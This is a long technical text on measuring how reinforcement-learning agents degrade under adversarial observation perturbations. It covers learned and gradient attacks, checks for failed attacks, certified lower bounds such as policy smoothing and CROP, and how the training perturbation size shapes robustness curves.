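Learned attackers can fail because of a badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky random seed, so Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each of 24 policies. The policies covered eight training methods on three tasks, with one policy for each combination of method and task. The attackers came from three families and covered 776 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds.

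| Attack family | Combinations of settings | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Every attacker ran for 1,000 episodes. The full evaluation took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single core, excluding policy training and the additional tests used to select which agents to report. Each victim trained for 2 million simulated steps, and its attackers trained for about 4 billion in total.

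This computation covered only one epsilon per task. Evaluating five perturbation sizes would take about 6,900 CPU-hours per policy and about 166,000 for all 24 policies, which helps explain why full degradation curves with trained attackers are rare.

The results on HalfCheetah at an epsilon of 0.15 differ greatly between policies. The policy that fell from 5,666 to −89 was trained with WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with good worst-case value. A policy trained with Radial, which minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack, fell only from 4,054 to 4,028. The WocaR-RL policy therefore scored about 1,600 points higher than the Radial policy without an attack, but more than 4,100 points lower under attack.

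The Radial result could mean that no attack within 0.15 does much harm, or that all the attackers failed. The policy's returns under the three attack families were 4,028, 4,037 and 4,033, which is some evidence for robustness because the families search in different ways. Testing the same attackers at much larger perturbation sizes would provide better evidence. A collapse in return would show that they can at least hurt this policy. The result doesn't extend to Radial policies in general, since the return of the one on Walker2d fell from 3,114 to 543.

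PA-AD had the most attackers and used about two-thirds of the computing, but it produced the lowest return for only 3 of the 24 policies. Robust Sarsa, which used the least computing, produced the lowest return for 13, and SA-RL for 8. Many of the differences are small, but one Walker2d policy scored 2,667 under Robust Sarsa, 3,108 under SA-RL and 1,603 under PA-AD. Leaving out PA-AD would have overstated that policy's lowest return by more than 1,000.

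The agents in the published table are not typical of their training methods. Andam and colleagues first chose agents with good clean returns, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported the agent that performed best under attack. This procedure favours robust agents, but also agents whose attackers happened to train poorly.

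One could also search for good attack settings automatically instead of trying every combination in a grid. Zhang and colleagues, in their *ARB4WM* benchmark, describe WMAttack, which does this for world-model agents. Within a fixed computing budget, it searches over the attack type, perturbation size, number of gradient steps, number of restarts and timing, using earlier results to decide what to try next. According to their description, it finds stronger attacks than settings chosen by hand. To produce a degradation curve, such a search would have to run separately at each fixed perturbation size (epsilon).

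### Checks for a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues collected a list of checks for tests of image classifiers, and most of them carry over to agents.

The damage must not shrink as epsilon grows. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives an extreme example of a curve that breaks this rule. An image classifier trained on FGSM perturbations of size 16/255 correctly classified 71% of clean images, 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was 0% at both sizes.

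The cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer help find harmful inputs, although those inputs still exist. Gomes found that in such networks the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again. FGSM follows the initial rise and overshoots it.

Iterated attacks should also do more harm than one-step attacks. Checking this for agents requires measuring both the attack's loss and the agent's return, because gradient attacks maximise a loss at each time step, not the damage to the whole episode. If PGD reaches a lower loss than FGSM, the search is failing, perhaps because the step size is wrong. If PGD reaches a higher loss but the agent earns a higher return than under FGSM, the loss is a poor proxy for the return, and more gradient steps may not help.

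If an attack has converged, giving it more compute should not lower the measured robustness. For gradient attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack does no better, and trying at least ten random starting points. They argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker stopping early. The equivalent check for learned attackers is to train them for twice as long, with more seeds and settings. Plotting the agent's lowest return against the number of attackers tried would show whether the search has levelled off.

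The curve must reach its floor once epsilon is large enough. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so a classifier can only guess. An agent's floor is harder to know, but one way to estimate it is to train an attacker that directly picks the agent's action from those the policy would take under some observation. If the measured curve levels off well above that estimate, the observation attack is probably failing.

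Two further comparisons can expose masked gradients. An attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't, so a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack is a warning sign. An attack used to test a defended policy should also succeed against an undefended policy for the same task. If it doesn't, its failure against the defended policy is only weak evidence that the policy is robust.

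Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. Feature Scatter, a published defence that Gomes tested, shows why passing is not enough. Its accuracy fell from 87% on clean images to 67.5% under PGD at 8/255, 61.5% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit. PGD also did more damage than FGSM at both sizes. These results pass three tests, because larger perturbations did more damage, the iterative attack beat the single-step one, and the unlimited attack reduced accuracy to zero. But AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced accuracy to 39% at 8/255, so PGD had overstated it by 28.5 percentage points. The only sign of the problem was that a gradient-free attack beat PGD at 8/255, by half a point.

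### Repairing a curve that rises

Since an attacker found at a smaller epsilon remains available at a larger one, a tester can repair a rising curve without running new attacks. The repaired value at each epsilon is the lowest return that any attack found at that size or below:

$$\hat J(\epsilon_k) = \min_{j \le k}\; \min_{a}\; J_a(\epsilon_j),$$

where $J_a(\epsilon_j)$ is the return measured under attack $a$ at size $\epsilon_j$. This is the lower envelope with the smaller attacks included. Because $\epsilon_0 = 0$ is one of the sizes, the repaired curve can never rise above the clean return.

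The following invented figures show the repair for a single attack.

| Epsilon | Measured return | Repaired return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 0.10 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 0.15 | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| 0.20 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
| 0.25 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The flat stretch between 0.10 and 0.20 shows only that the attack found nothing better at those sizes. The policy's worst-case return there may be much lower, so it helps to publish the measured values next to the repaired ones.

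A learned attacker's network often outputs numbers between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by epsilon. If a tester runs an attacker trained at 0.10 with a multiplier of 0.15, the perturbations change and the attack may become weaker. To reuse the attacker correctly, the tester keeps the multiplier at 0.10. The tester can then continue training that attacker at 0.15 and keep whichever version does more harm.

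The repair can't correct the results of an attack that fails at every perturbation size. It would change the FGSM accuracies for Gomes's classifier from 71%, 77% and 88.5% to 71% at all three sizes, but the true accuracy at the last two is 0%.

Combining attacks can sometimes lower the envelope further. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing the most harmful attack separately for each image. For an agent, the tester can similarly choose the most harmful attack for each starting position. Suppose a robot scores 4,000 if it stays up and 400 if it falls. Attack A makes it fall from half of the starting positions, and attack B makes it fall from the other half. Each attack alone lowers the average score to 2,200, but an attacker who can see the starting position and picks the attack that works there lowers it to 400. If the episodes involve chance, the tester must choose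 the attack for each position using one set of episodes and measure the return on a new set, since otherwise luck will make the combined attack look stronger than it is.

### Reading a benchmark with these checks

The June 2026 benchmark *RoAd-RL* is a useful case because it covers many combinations of agents, attacks and defences, and some of its results fail the checks. It tests DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft lands on a pad, and on Highway, a driving task. The paper reports 192 configurations, from six agents, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings, but its results table shows only seven of the defence settings. The missing one is probably clipping observations to a fixed range, which the library includes.

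Each configuration runs at epsilons of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. The benchmark then divides the area under the degradation curve by the area for the same agent with no attack, so 1 means no loss. Besides FGSM and PGD, it uses JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings in each iteration. The undefended agents scored as follows:

| Task and agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
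|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

For the LunarLander DQN agent, one-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD. *RoAd-RL* suggests that a single gradient step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent acts differently. That could explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD works less well.

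The step size may explain this result, though nobody appears to have tested it. By default, the library's PGD takes ten steps of size ε/10, so a reading moves by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If the sign is positive seven times and negative three times, the reading ends up only 0.4ε from its true value. FGSM moves every reading by the full ε unless its gradient is exactly zero. Gomes's PGD took 25 steps of ε/10, so a reading could change direction a few times and still move by the full ε. Repeating the *RoAd-RL* test with larger steps, and recording the loss that each attack reaches, would test this explanation. The difference between 0.793 and 0.848 could also be partly sampling error.

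The SAC agent on LunarLander shows the opposite pattern. FGSM reduces its performance by about 3%, while PGD reduces it by at least 41%, so testing with FGSM alone would make the agent look far more robust than it is.

The two agents also faced different perturbation limits. The library uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, and the $\ell_2$ norm for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. At an epsilon of 0.05, an attacker can change all eight of LunarLander's readings by 0.05 against DQN, but by only about 0.018 each against SAC if it changes them equally. The SAC agent lost more even though its attacker had a smaller set of perturbations to choose from. The agents also had different controls, so we still can't use the scores to rank DQN against SAC in general.

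The PPO agent's scores on LunarLander are all above 1, which is impossible for a worst-case curve. *RoAd-RL* attributes these scores to small perturbations sometimes improving the agent's behaviour by chance, not to robustness. The agent was already weak before the attacks, with a best training reward of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN. Repairing the curve would cap its score at 1, but the attacks would still have failed to find harmful perturbations over most of the range.

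On Highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks and with every defence in the table. One of those defences rounds each reading to 16 levels, and others replace readings that look unusual. Such changes should alter at least a few actions if the policy uses its observations. The policy may have learned to act the same way regardless of its observations, or the altered observations may never have reached it. Replacing every observation with random numbers would help separate these explanations. If those numbers reach the policy and the return stays the same, the policy doesn't use its observations in any way that affects the return.

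The attacks also had no apparent effect on the Highway SAC agent, which scored between 1.002 and 1.004. But its score fell to between 0.530 and 0.547 when a defence replaced each observation with the average of the last three, so some changes to its observations can remove almost half of its return. Those changes may be larger than the sweep's limit of 0.05, in which case the sweep stopped too early, or the attacks may have missed harmful perturbations within that limit. Extending the sweep until the return collapses would show whether the attacks can harm this agent at all.

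The results for defended agents are upper estimates for another reason. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker should have access to the whole defence, but the library's attacks receive only the observation, the policy and the budget. The same averaging defence raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could push several consecutive observations in the same direction to shift the average.

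## Lower bounds that hold for every attack

The return measured under an attack is an upper estimate of the worst-case return. A certificate is a proven lower bound on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented.

If a tester has both a lower and an upper bound for the same policy and the same kind of budget, the worst-case return must lie between them. The invented figures below are for a policy with a clean return of 4,000 on a task without negative rewards.

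| Epsilon | Lowest return under attack | Certified return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,900 | 3,600 | 300 |
| 0.04 | 3,500 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| 0.06 | 2,600 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 0.08 | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |

The worst-case return at each epsilon lies somewhere in the gap, which a better attack or a better proof can narrow. At 0.08 the certificate adds nothing, because the return could not be negative anyway. The two columns also show that the critical epsilon for a return of 2,000 lies between 0.04, where the certificate guarantees 2,400, and 0.08, where an attack lowered the return to 1,700.

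Many certificates rely on sampled episodes, so they hold with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Many also apply only to a modified version of the policy, so the tester has to attack that version to get a matching upper estimate.

### Certified actions and certified returns

The simplest certificates cover a single action. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes a certified radius for each state, within which provably no perturbation can change the policy's action. The action certification rate at a given epsilon is the share of time steps whose radius is at least epsilon.

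If the certification rate is 100% in a deterministic environment, the attacker can't change any of the agent's actions, so the return is certified too. Below 100%, the rate is a poor guide to the return. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, a crash ends the episode, and 990 of its actions are certified. The other ten come as it approaches a junction at step 50. If the attacker changes one of them from braking to accelerating, the car crashes and earns about 50 points, despite a certification rate of 99%. The rate also covers only the states the car visits without an attack, and one changed action can take it to states nobody checked.

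The reverse can also happen, since a Pong agent's uncertified actions may all come when a wrong move is harmless. Kumar and colleagues cite this as a reason to certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change.

### Policy smoothing

Their method, policy smoothing, works as follows:

1. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each new observation, both in training and afterwards.
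2. The tester runs many episodes with the noise but no attacker, and records the share $p$ in which the return reaches some level, such as winning a round of Pong. To allow for sampling error, the tester uses the low end of a confidence interval for $p$.
3. If an attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of $B$ for the whole episode, the share of episodes that reach that level is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

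where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

4. The tester repeats this for every level of return and combines the results into a lower bound on the expected return.

If $B$ is much smaller than σ, the noise makes the observations that the policy receives under attack nearly as likely to occur without an attack. The policy therefore can't behave very differently on average.

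Researchers had already proved a similar result for image classifiers, but it doesn't carry over directly to agents. An agent's actions can reveal what noise it drew at earlier steps, and an attacker can use that to choose later perturbations. Most of the mathematics in the paper is devoted to proving that the attacker still can't beat the bound.

In CartPole, for example, the agent earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 200, so its expected return is the sum of its chances of surviving to each step. If each of those chances is at least 98% with noise alone, each is still at least 85% against an attack with budget σ, which gives a certified return of 171. At 2σ, the certified return is 104.

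Kumar and colleagues calculated certificates for smoothed agents at 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes per task. They compared these guarantees with how undefended agents performed under attack. To save budget, the attack perturbs an observation only if this makes the agent choose an action worth much less than the best one, and it stops enlarging the perturbation as soon as the choice changes. On CartPole and on a version of Pong that ends after one point, undefended agents did worse under this attack than smoothed agents are guaranteed to do under any attack with the same budget.

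The researchers also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging over 128 samples of noise to find useful perturbations. These agents lost much less than the certificate allows. The certificate may be loose for these tasks, or the attack may be weak, and the researchers say they can't tell which. The attack could be weak because it targets the agent's average preferences under noise, whereas the agent acts on a single noisy observation.

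The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, where the certified return was no better than what an undefended agent earned under attack. The proof has to allow for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong losing one point hardly affects the next.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the mean return differently in *ReCePS*. They use convex optimisation to find the lowest mean return among all distributions of episodes within a given statistical distance of the unattacked one. They report higher certified returns than policy smoothing gives on CartPole and Freeway at larger budgets, with the clearest gain on Freeway. They also extend certificates to $\ell_1$ budgets and to attackers who change a limited number of actions.

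The reported gain needs an explanation, because policy smoothing's bound is already the best possible for a method that uses only returns measured under noise. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget to change one number in the first observation, and the return falls exactly to the bound. No valid method of this type could therefore do better with unlimited test episodes. A real gain would have to come from losing less information when the number of episodes or return levels is limited.

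### Certified return curves in CROP

Wu and colleagues limit the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation at each step, rather than over the whole episode, and give three lower bounds on the return.

The first is a bound on the mean. It starts at the average return under noise and falls in a straight line as epsilon grows:

$$\underline{J}_E = \bar J - \frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

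Here $\bar J$ is the average return under noise, $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns the game allows, and $H$ is the number of steps. Even for an agent with $\bar J = J_{\max}$, the bound falls to $J_{\min}$ once $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ reaches 1.25σ.

The second bound is on the median return. If $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$ equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns under noise alone. If it equals 2σ, the median is at least the 2nd percentile. This bound was much tighter than the first in the experiments. But a median can stay high while a large minority of episodes fail, so the bound shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as mean returns. Mu and colleagues add that these certificates cover only attackers who don't adapt to what happens during the episode.

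The third bound comes from a search through everything the attacker could make the agent do. It requires a deterministic environment and a modified policy, which averages its action values over many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. For each state, calculate how large epsilon must be before the attacker might induce the second-best action, the third-best, and so on.
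2. Start at an epsilon of zero, where only one course of events is possible.
3. Raise epsilon to the next value at which a new action becomes possible somewhere, and play out every new course of events.
4. Record the lowest return among them all as the certified return at that epsilon.

The result is a curve shaped like a staircase, since nothing changes between one critical value and the next. The radius for the second-best action is

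$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.03, the radius is 0.0038. That is about the size of changing one pixel by a single grey level.

If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, the search must cover about a million possible sequences of actions. Wu and colleagues abandon a branch once its total reward reaches the lowest return found so far. This is safe if rewards can't be negative, but in the worst case the search still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

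They tested nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving task. For some policies, the certified return from the search equalled the return under a PGD attack over a wide range of epsilon, so the worst-case return is known at those values. Other policies had equal returns under attack but very different certificates, so the attack alone would have made them look equally robust.

### Choosing the amount of noise

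More noise makes a given perturbation matter less, but it also makes the agent play worse. The table below applies the policy-smoothing formula to a hypothetical agent that wins 99% of its games at a noise level of 0.1 and 90% at 0.2.

| Episode budget | Certified win rate, σ = 0.1 | Certified win rate, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 41% |
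| 0.4 | 5% | 24% |

The curves cross just above 0.2, so the better noise level depends on the budget. No single agent has the higher value in every row, because the noise level must be set before the attack is known.

How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on the game. Wu and colleagues used noise levels of up to 1.0 on Freeway, but found that 0.01 to 0.03 suited most methods on Pong. On Freeway, raising the noise steadily improved the certificates of policies trained with Radial or with the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues, but barely improved those of policies with standard training. On Pong, the search gave non-zero certificates only for small noise levels and a small range of epsilon.

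The number of test episodes also limits the certified range. If an agent wins all 10,000 test games, we can be 95% confident that its true win rate is at least 99.97%. Its certified win rate then drops to 50% at a budget of 3.4σ, even if the agent would never lose under noise.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues, who developed the Radial training method, proposed a measure called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. It needs much less computation because it follows one bad course of events instead of searching through all of them.

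At each step, the tester calculates an upper and a lower bound on the value the network could give each action, over all observations within epsilon of the true one. An action counts as reachable if its upper bound is at least as high as every other action's lower bound. The tester then makes the agent take the reachable action with the lowest estimated value at the true observation, and continues from the resulting state.

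Suppose the network's values for three actions are as follows:

| Action | Value at the true observation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Stay | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Down | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

"Down" is unreachable, because its value can't exceed 1.5 and "up" is always worth at least 1.7. "Stay" is reachable and worth less than "up", so the agent stays.

The total reward from this procedure can be too low because the bounds are cautious, so perhaps no single observation within epsilon would make the agent stay. It can also be too high because the lowest-valued action now may not lead to the lowest return later, as with the robot that an attacker first has to move to the edge of a drop. The result is therefore neither a certificate nor the return of a real attack. But if the environment is deterministic and only one action is reachable at every step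 of an episode, the procedure proves that the attacker can't change the return.

### Certificates for risk-averse returns

A mean can hide rare disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises them:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

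where $R$ is the return. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A policy that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth has a mean of 9, but with β at −0.6 it scores only 3.8. A policy that always earns 8 scores 8.

The method adapts *ReCePS* and again needs a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its observations. It also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation of the episode. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, the theorem behind policy smoothing ensures that the bound still holds when attackers spread out their perturbations. The paper also claims to cover $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 2$, but there the assumption limits which attacks the bound covers, because an attacker can fit a larger total $\ell_2$ change into the same budget by spreading it over many steps.

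Li and colleagues calculated certificates for LunarLander, CartPole and the problem of when to repair a deteriorating machine. They didn't run any attacks, so we don't know how tight the bounds are at any budget. On LunarLander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20 times that. By the policy-smoothing formula, an outcome with a 99% chance under noise has a guaranteed chance of only about 5% at a budget of 0.2. At budgets from 0.2 to 1, a valid certificate can guarantee performance little better than the policy's worst episodes under noise.

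Training policies to avoid risk generally raised their certificates, especially at larger budgets. On LunarLander, the certificates improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8. The repair problem suggests a reason. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so it takes a larger error in the reading to make it leave a badly worn machine alone. But a policy that is too cautious pays for many unnecessary repairs.

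### Whether the certified budgets are large enough to matter

Attack studies often use perturbations far larger than policy smoothing can certify. On Pong, changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level is an $\ell_2$ change of 0.33. An episode of one point lasts about 100 frames, so the $\ell_2$ change over the whole episode is 3.3. If an agent wins 99% of points under noise, certifying that it still wins half of them under this attack would require a noise level of 1.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For Walker2d at the usual epsilon of 0.05, the episode budget is about 6.5, and the same calculation gives noise of 2.8 standard deviations on every sensor reading, which would leave a robot hardly able to walk.

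Kumar and colleagues reply that nobody can improve their bound without restrictive assumptions about the task. They are right, but a bound that assumes nothing about the task must also hold for tasks much more fragile than Pong. The episode budget also makes the test harder than a per-step limit would.

The search used by Wu and colleagues answers the objection better. It keeps the per-step limit and follows what would actually happen in the game, so its certified lower bounds could match the returns measured under attack on some tasks. It requires a deterministic environment, a short list of actions and a manageable number of branches. A walking robot with continuous torques has no such list, so at the usual perturbation sizes its degradation curve still depends on the quality of the attacks.

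## How the epsilon used in training shapes the test curve

A policy's degradation curve depends partly on its training epsilon, the size of the perturbations used in training. The return often changes little until the test epsilon reaches about that size, and then drops. Training against larger perturbations can move the drop to a larger test epsilon, but it can also lower the clean return or stop the policy from learning the task.

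### Why robustness often ends near the training epsilon

Robust training penalises a policy for errors on perturbed versions of the observations it meets, but only for perturbations up to the training epsilon. Suppose a Pong policy should move up, and training penalises it if any perturbation of up to 0.05 would change that choice. Once no such perturbation changes the choice, the penalty is zero, and making the choice safe out to 0.08 would not reduce it further, so a perturbation of 0.051 could still change the choice.

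Some protection usually carries over to perturbations larger than the training epsilon. Suppose that epsilon is 0.05, and shifting any observation by up to that amount changes a robot's torque by at most 0.02. A shift of 0.10 is two shifts of 0.05, so it changes the torque by at most 0.04. This argument works only if the limit also holds around the halfway observation, but training enforces it only around observations that the policy meets. If the halfway observation is a combination of angles and speeds that no walking robot produces, the second shift could change the torque by any amount. The curve may therefore fall gradually or sharply beyond the training epsilon, so robustness to larger perturbations has to be tested directly.

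### How training methods use epsilon

Robust regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues grows with the largest change in the policy's actions that any perturbation within epsilon could cause. Radial computes bounds on the actions the network could output under perturbations within epsilon, then trains the policy on the worst case those bounds allow, where good actions are least likely and bad actions most likely. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return when an attacker always induces the worst action it can, and trains the policy to favour actions for which this estimate is high.

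Training against an attacker alternates between training the attacker and training the policy. The attacker learns to perturb the current policy's observations by at most epsilon, and the policy then trains on episodes with those perturbations. This exposes the policy to errors that build up over many steps, but training the attacker requires extra simulation.

A method can train with a different perturbation size from the one in its results table. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, the original WocaR-RL code computed the attacker's reachable actions with an epsilon of 0.01 on every task. The customary test values on MuJoCo are 5 to 15 times as large, so that part of the training prepared the policy for much smaller perturbations than it faced in the tests. The original code for the smoothness penalty had a different bug. The code starts its search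 for the most harmful perturbation at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to get started. The bug nearly removed that noise early in training, and most later codebases inherited the bug.

### What a larger training epsilon costs

Suppose a car must brake when the gap to the car in front is 10 metres or less. If an attacker can shift the gap reading by up to 1 metre, a safe policy has to brake at every reading up to 11 metres. If the attacker can shift it by up to 5 metres, the policy has to brake at every reading up to 15 metres, so it brakes needlessly at 14 metres when nobody is attacking, which lowers its clean return.

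With a still larger epsilon, the policy may never learn the task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that always fails under attack gets no reward signal to learn from. They show a related problem in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal worth +1 while avoiding cells worth −1. When they allowed large changes to where each move could lead, a standard robust planning method produced a useless policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether, because that was the best response to such a strong attacker.

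The usual precaution is to increase epsilon gradually during training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* raises it from zero to its full value over the first 75% of the 2 million training steps, and says this is important for getting policies to learn when they train against an attacker.

Their own method, Advis, shows another way in which a large epsilon can disrupt training. It estimates the return under attack from ordinary, unattacked episodes, by giving each episode the weight

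$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that collected the episodes, and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the same pessimistic policy that Radial uses. Advis gives less weight to episodes that would be unlikely under attack. It needs neither an attacker nor an extra critic, but it multiplies the weights across time steps.

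Suppose a policy's torque has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every torque it chose in an episode was good and equal to the policy's average. If perturbations within epsilon can move that average by 0.1, each step multiplies the episode's weight by about 0.61, leaving 0.007 after ten steps. If a larger epsilon allows the average to move by 0.2, the weight after ten steps is about two billionths, and the episode contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The researchers reduce this problem by increasing epsilon slowly, computing weights over short stretches of an episode and limiting extreme values.

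### Fixed, random and adaptive training perturbations

Schott and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the perturbation size during training. A fixed-size attacker uses the same size at every step. A uniform attacker draws sizes at random, with every value between zero and a limit equally likely. Their adaptive attacker chooses a size to suit the agent's situation, so it can perturb the agent heavily on open ground and only slightly on a narrow bridge.

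The adaptive method depends on a number α between 0 and 1. For a given state and action, let $Q_{\mathrm{clean}}$ be the best return achievable without an attack and $Q_{\mathrm{wc}}$ the best achievable against the strongest attack in the permitted set. The attacker may use an attack only if a policy adapted to that attack could still achieve at least

$$Q_{\mathrm{wc}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\mathrm{clean}} - Q_{\mathrm{wc}}).$$

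α is the fraction of the gap between the worst-case and clean returns that must remain achievable under attack. If the worst-case return is 20 and the clean return is 100, an α of 0.6 means a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. If the worst-case return is 90 instead, the minimum is 96. Setting α to 0 permits every attack in the set, while setting it to 1 permits only attacks under which a well-adapted policy can still achieve the clean return.

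α also affects how much clean return the agent should give up for safety. Leaving aside a correction term, the agent learns to prefer a safer option when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean return. With an α of 0.6, a detour that lowers clean return by 10 points is worthwhile if it raises worst-case return by more than 15 points. With an α of 0.3, it needs to raise worst-case return by only about 4.3 points.

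Training with a larger set of permitted perturbations doesn't always make an agent more cautious. If the strongest attack reduces the return to the same minimum everywhere, no route is safer than any other in the worst case. Schott and colleagues prove that the same policy is then best with or without the adaptive attack.

Nobody can compute these best achievable returns for a simulated robot, so the practical version approximates them:

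1. A critic learns to estimate the return for any perturbation size, using a slightly older copy of the policy as a stand-in for the best one.
2. At each step, the attacker checks 40 sizes, from 0.3 down to almost zero, and finds the largest that keeps the estimated return above the required level.
3. It draws the actual size from an exponential distribution, arranged so that 99% of draws fall below that largest acceptable size. The rest can be larger, up to 0.5.
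4. A gradient attack perturbs the observation by the drawn size, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the policy's action.

The experiments used a single task, HalfCheetah, with perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. Schott and colleagues first trained a policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million steps under each kind of attack, with three random seeds per setting. They tested the trained policies at perturbation sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and plotted the returns without providing a table of values.

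Policies trained at one fixed perturbation size did well when tested at that size, but much less well at considerably smaller or larger sizes. Uniform training gave good returns over a wider range. Adaptive training did well for values of α between 0.3 and 0.7, and best at 0.6. In the main comparison, the policy trained with an α of 0.6 had a higher return than the others at every non-zero test size and kept more of its clean return. In the additional results, which include two other attacks, policies trained for one size sometimes did slightly better at that size.

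Training at a large fixed perturbation size doesn't protect a policy against small perturbations, probably because the attack always moves the observation by exactly the chosen size. A policy trained at 0.15 therefore encounters no perturbations of 0.05, and no accurate observations, during that phase. It may learn to correct for an error of 0.15 and then overcorrect when the error is smaller. If such a policy has a lower return at 0.05 than at 0.15, its return at 0.15 overstates its worst-case return for perturbations of up to 0.15.

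The advantage over uniform training may not come entirely from adapting to each state. Even where the adaptive attacker can use its maximum of 0.3, its exponential distribution gives an average perturbation of only about 0.065, and 78% of perturbations are below 0.1. Uniform draws between 0 and 0.3 average 0.15, and only a third are below 0.1. Schott and colleagues tried several limits for the uniform attacker, which addresses the difference in averages but not the difference in the shape of the distributions. To isolate the effect of adaptation, they would need to compare their method with one that draws from the same exponential distribution in every state.

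The largest perturbation tested was 0.2, which is within the adaptive policy's training range of up to 0.3 and occasionally 0.5. Spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 readings, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.2 is about 0.05 per reading, a third of the usual 0.15, even before allowing for differences in how the readings are scaled. The curves therefore support the claim that training with varied sizes gives broader robustness than training with a single size, but they don't show where the adaptive policy's return would collapse. All three attacks were simple one-step methods, and a trained attacker might reduce the return much further within the same range.

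### Testing past the training epsilon

The sweep in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* extends beyond the training epsilon on two of its three tasks. It uses Robust Sarsa attacks against policies trained with the smoothness penalty, Radial and Advis. The clean returns below come from the main experiments.

| Task and training epsilon | Method | Clean | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
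|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Smoothness penalty | 4,903 | 3,941 | 3,909 | – | 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Radial | 4,054 | 4,035 | 4,036 | – | 4,028 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Advis | 4,781 | 4,644 | 4,575 | – | 4,119 |
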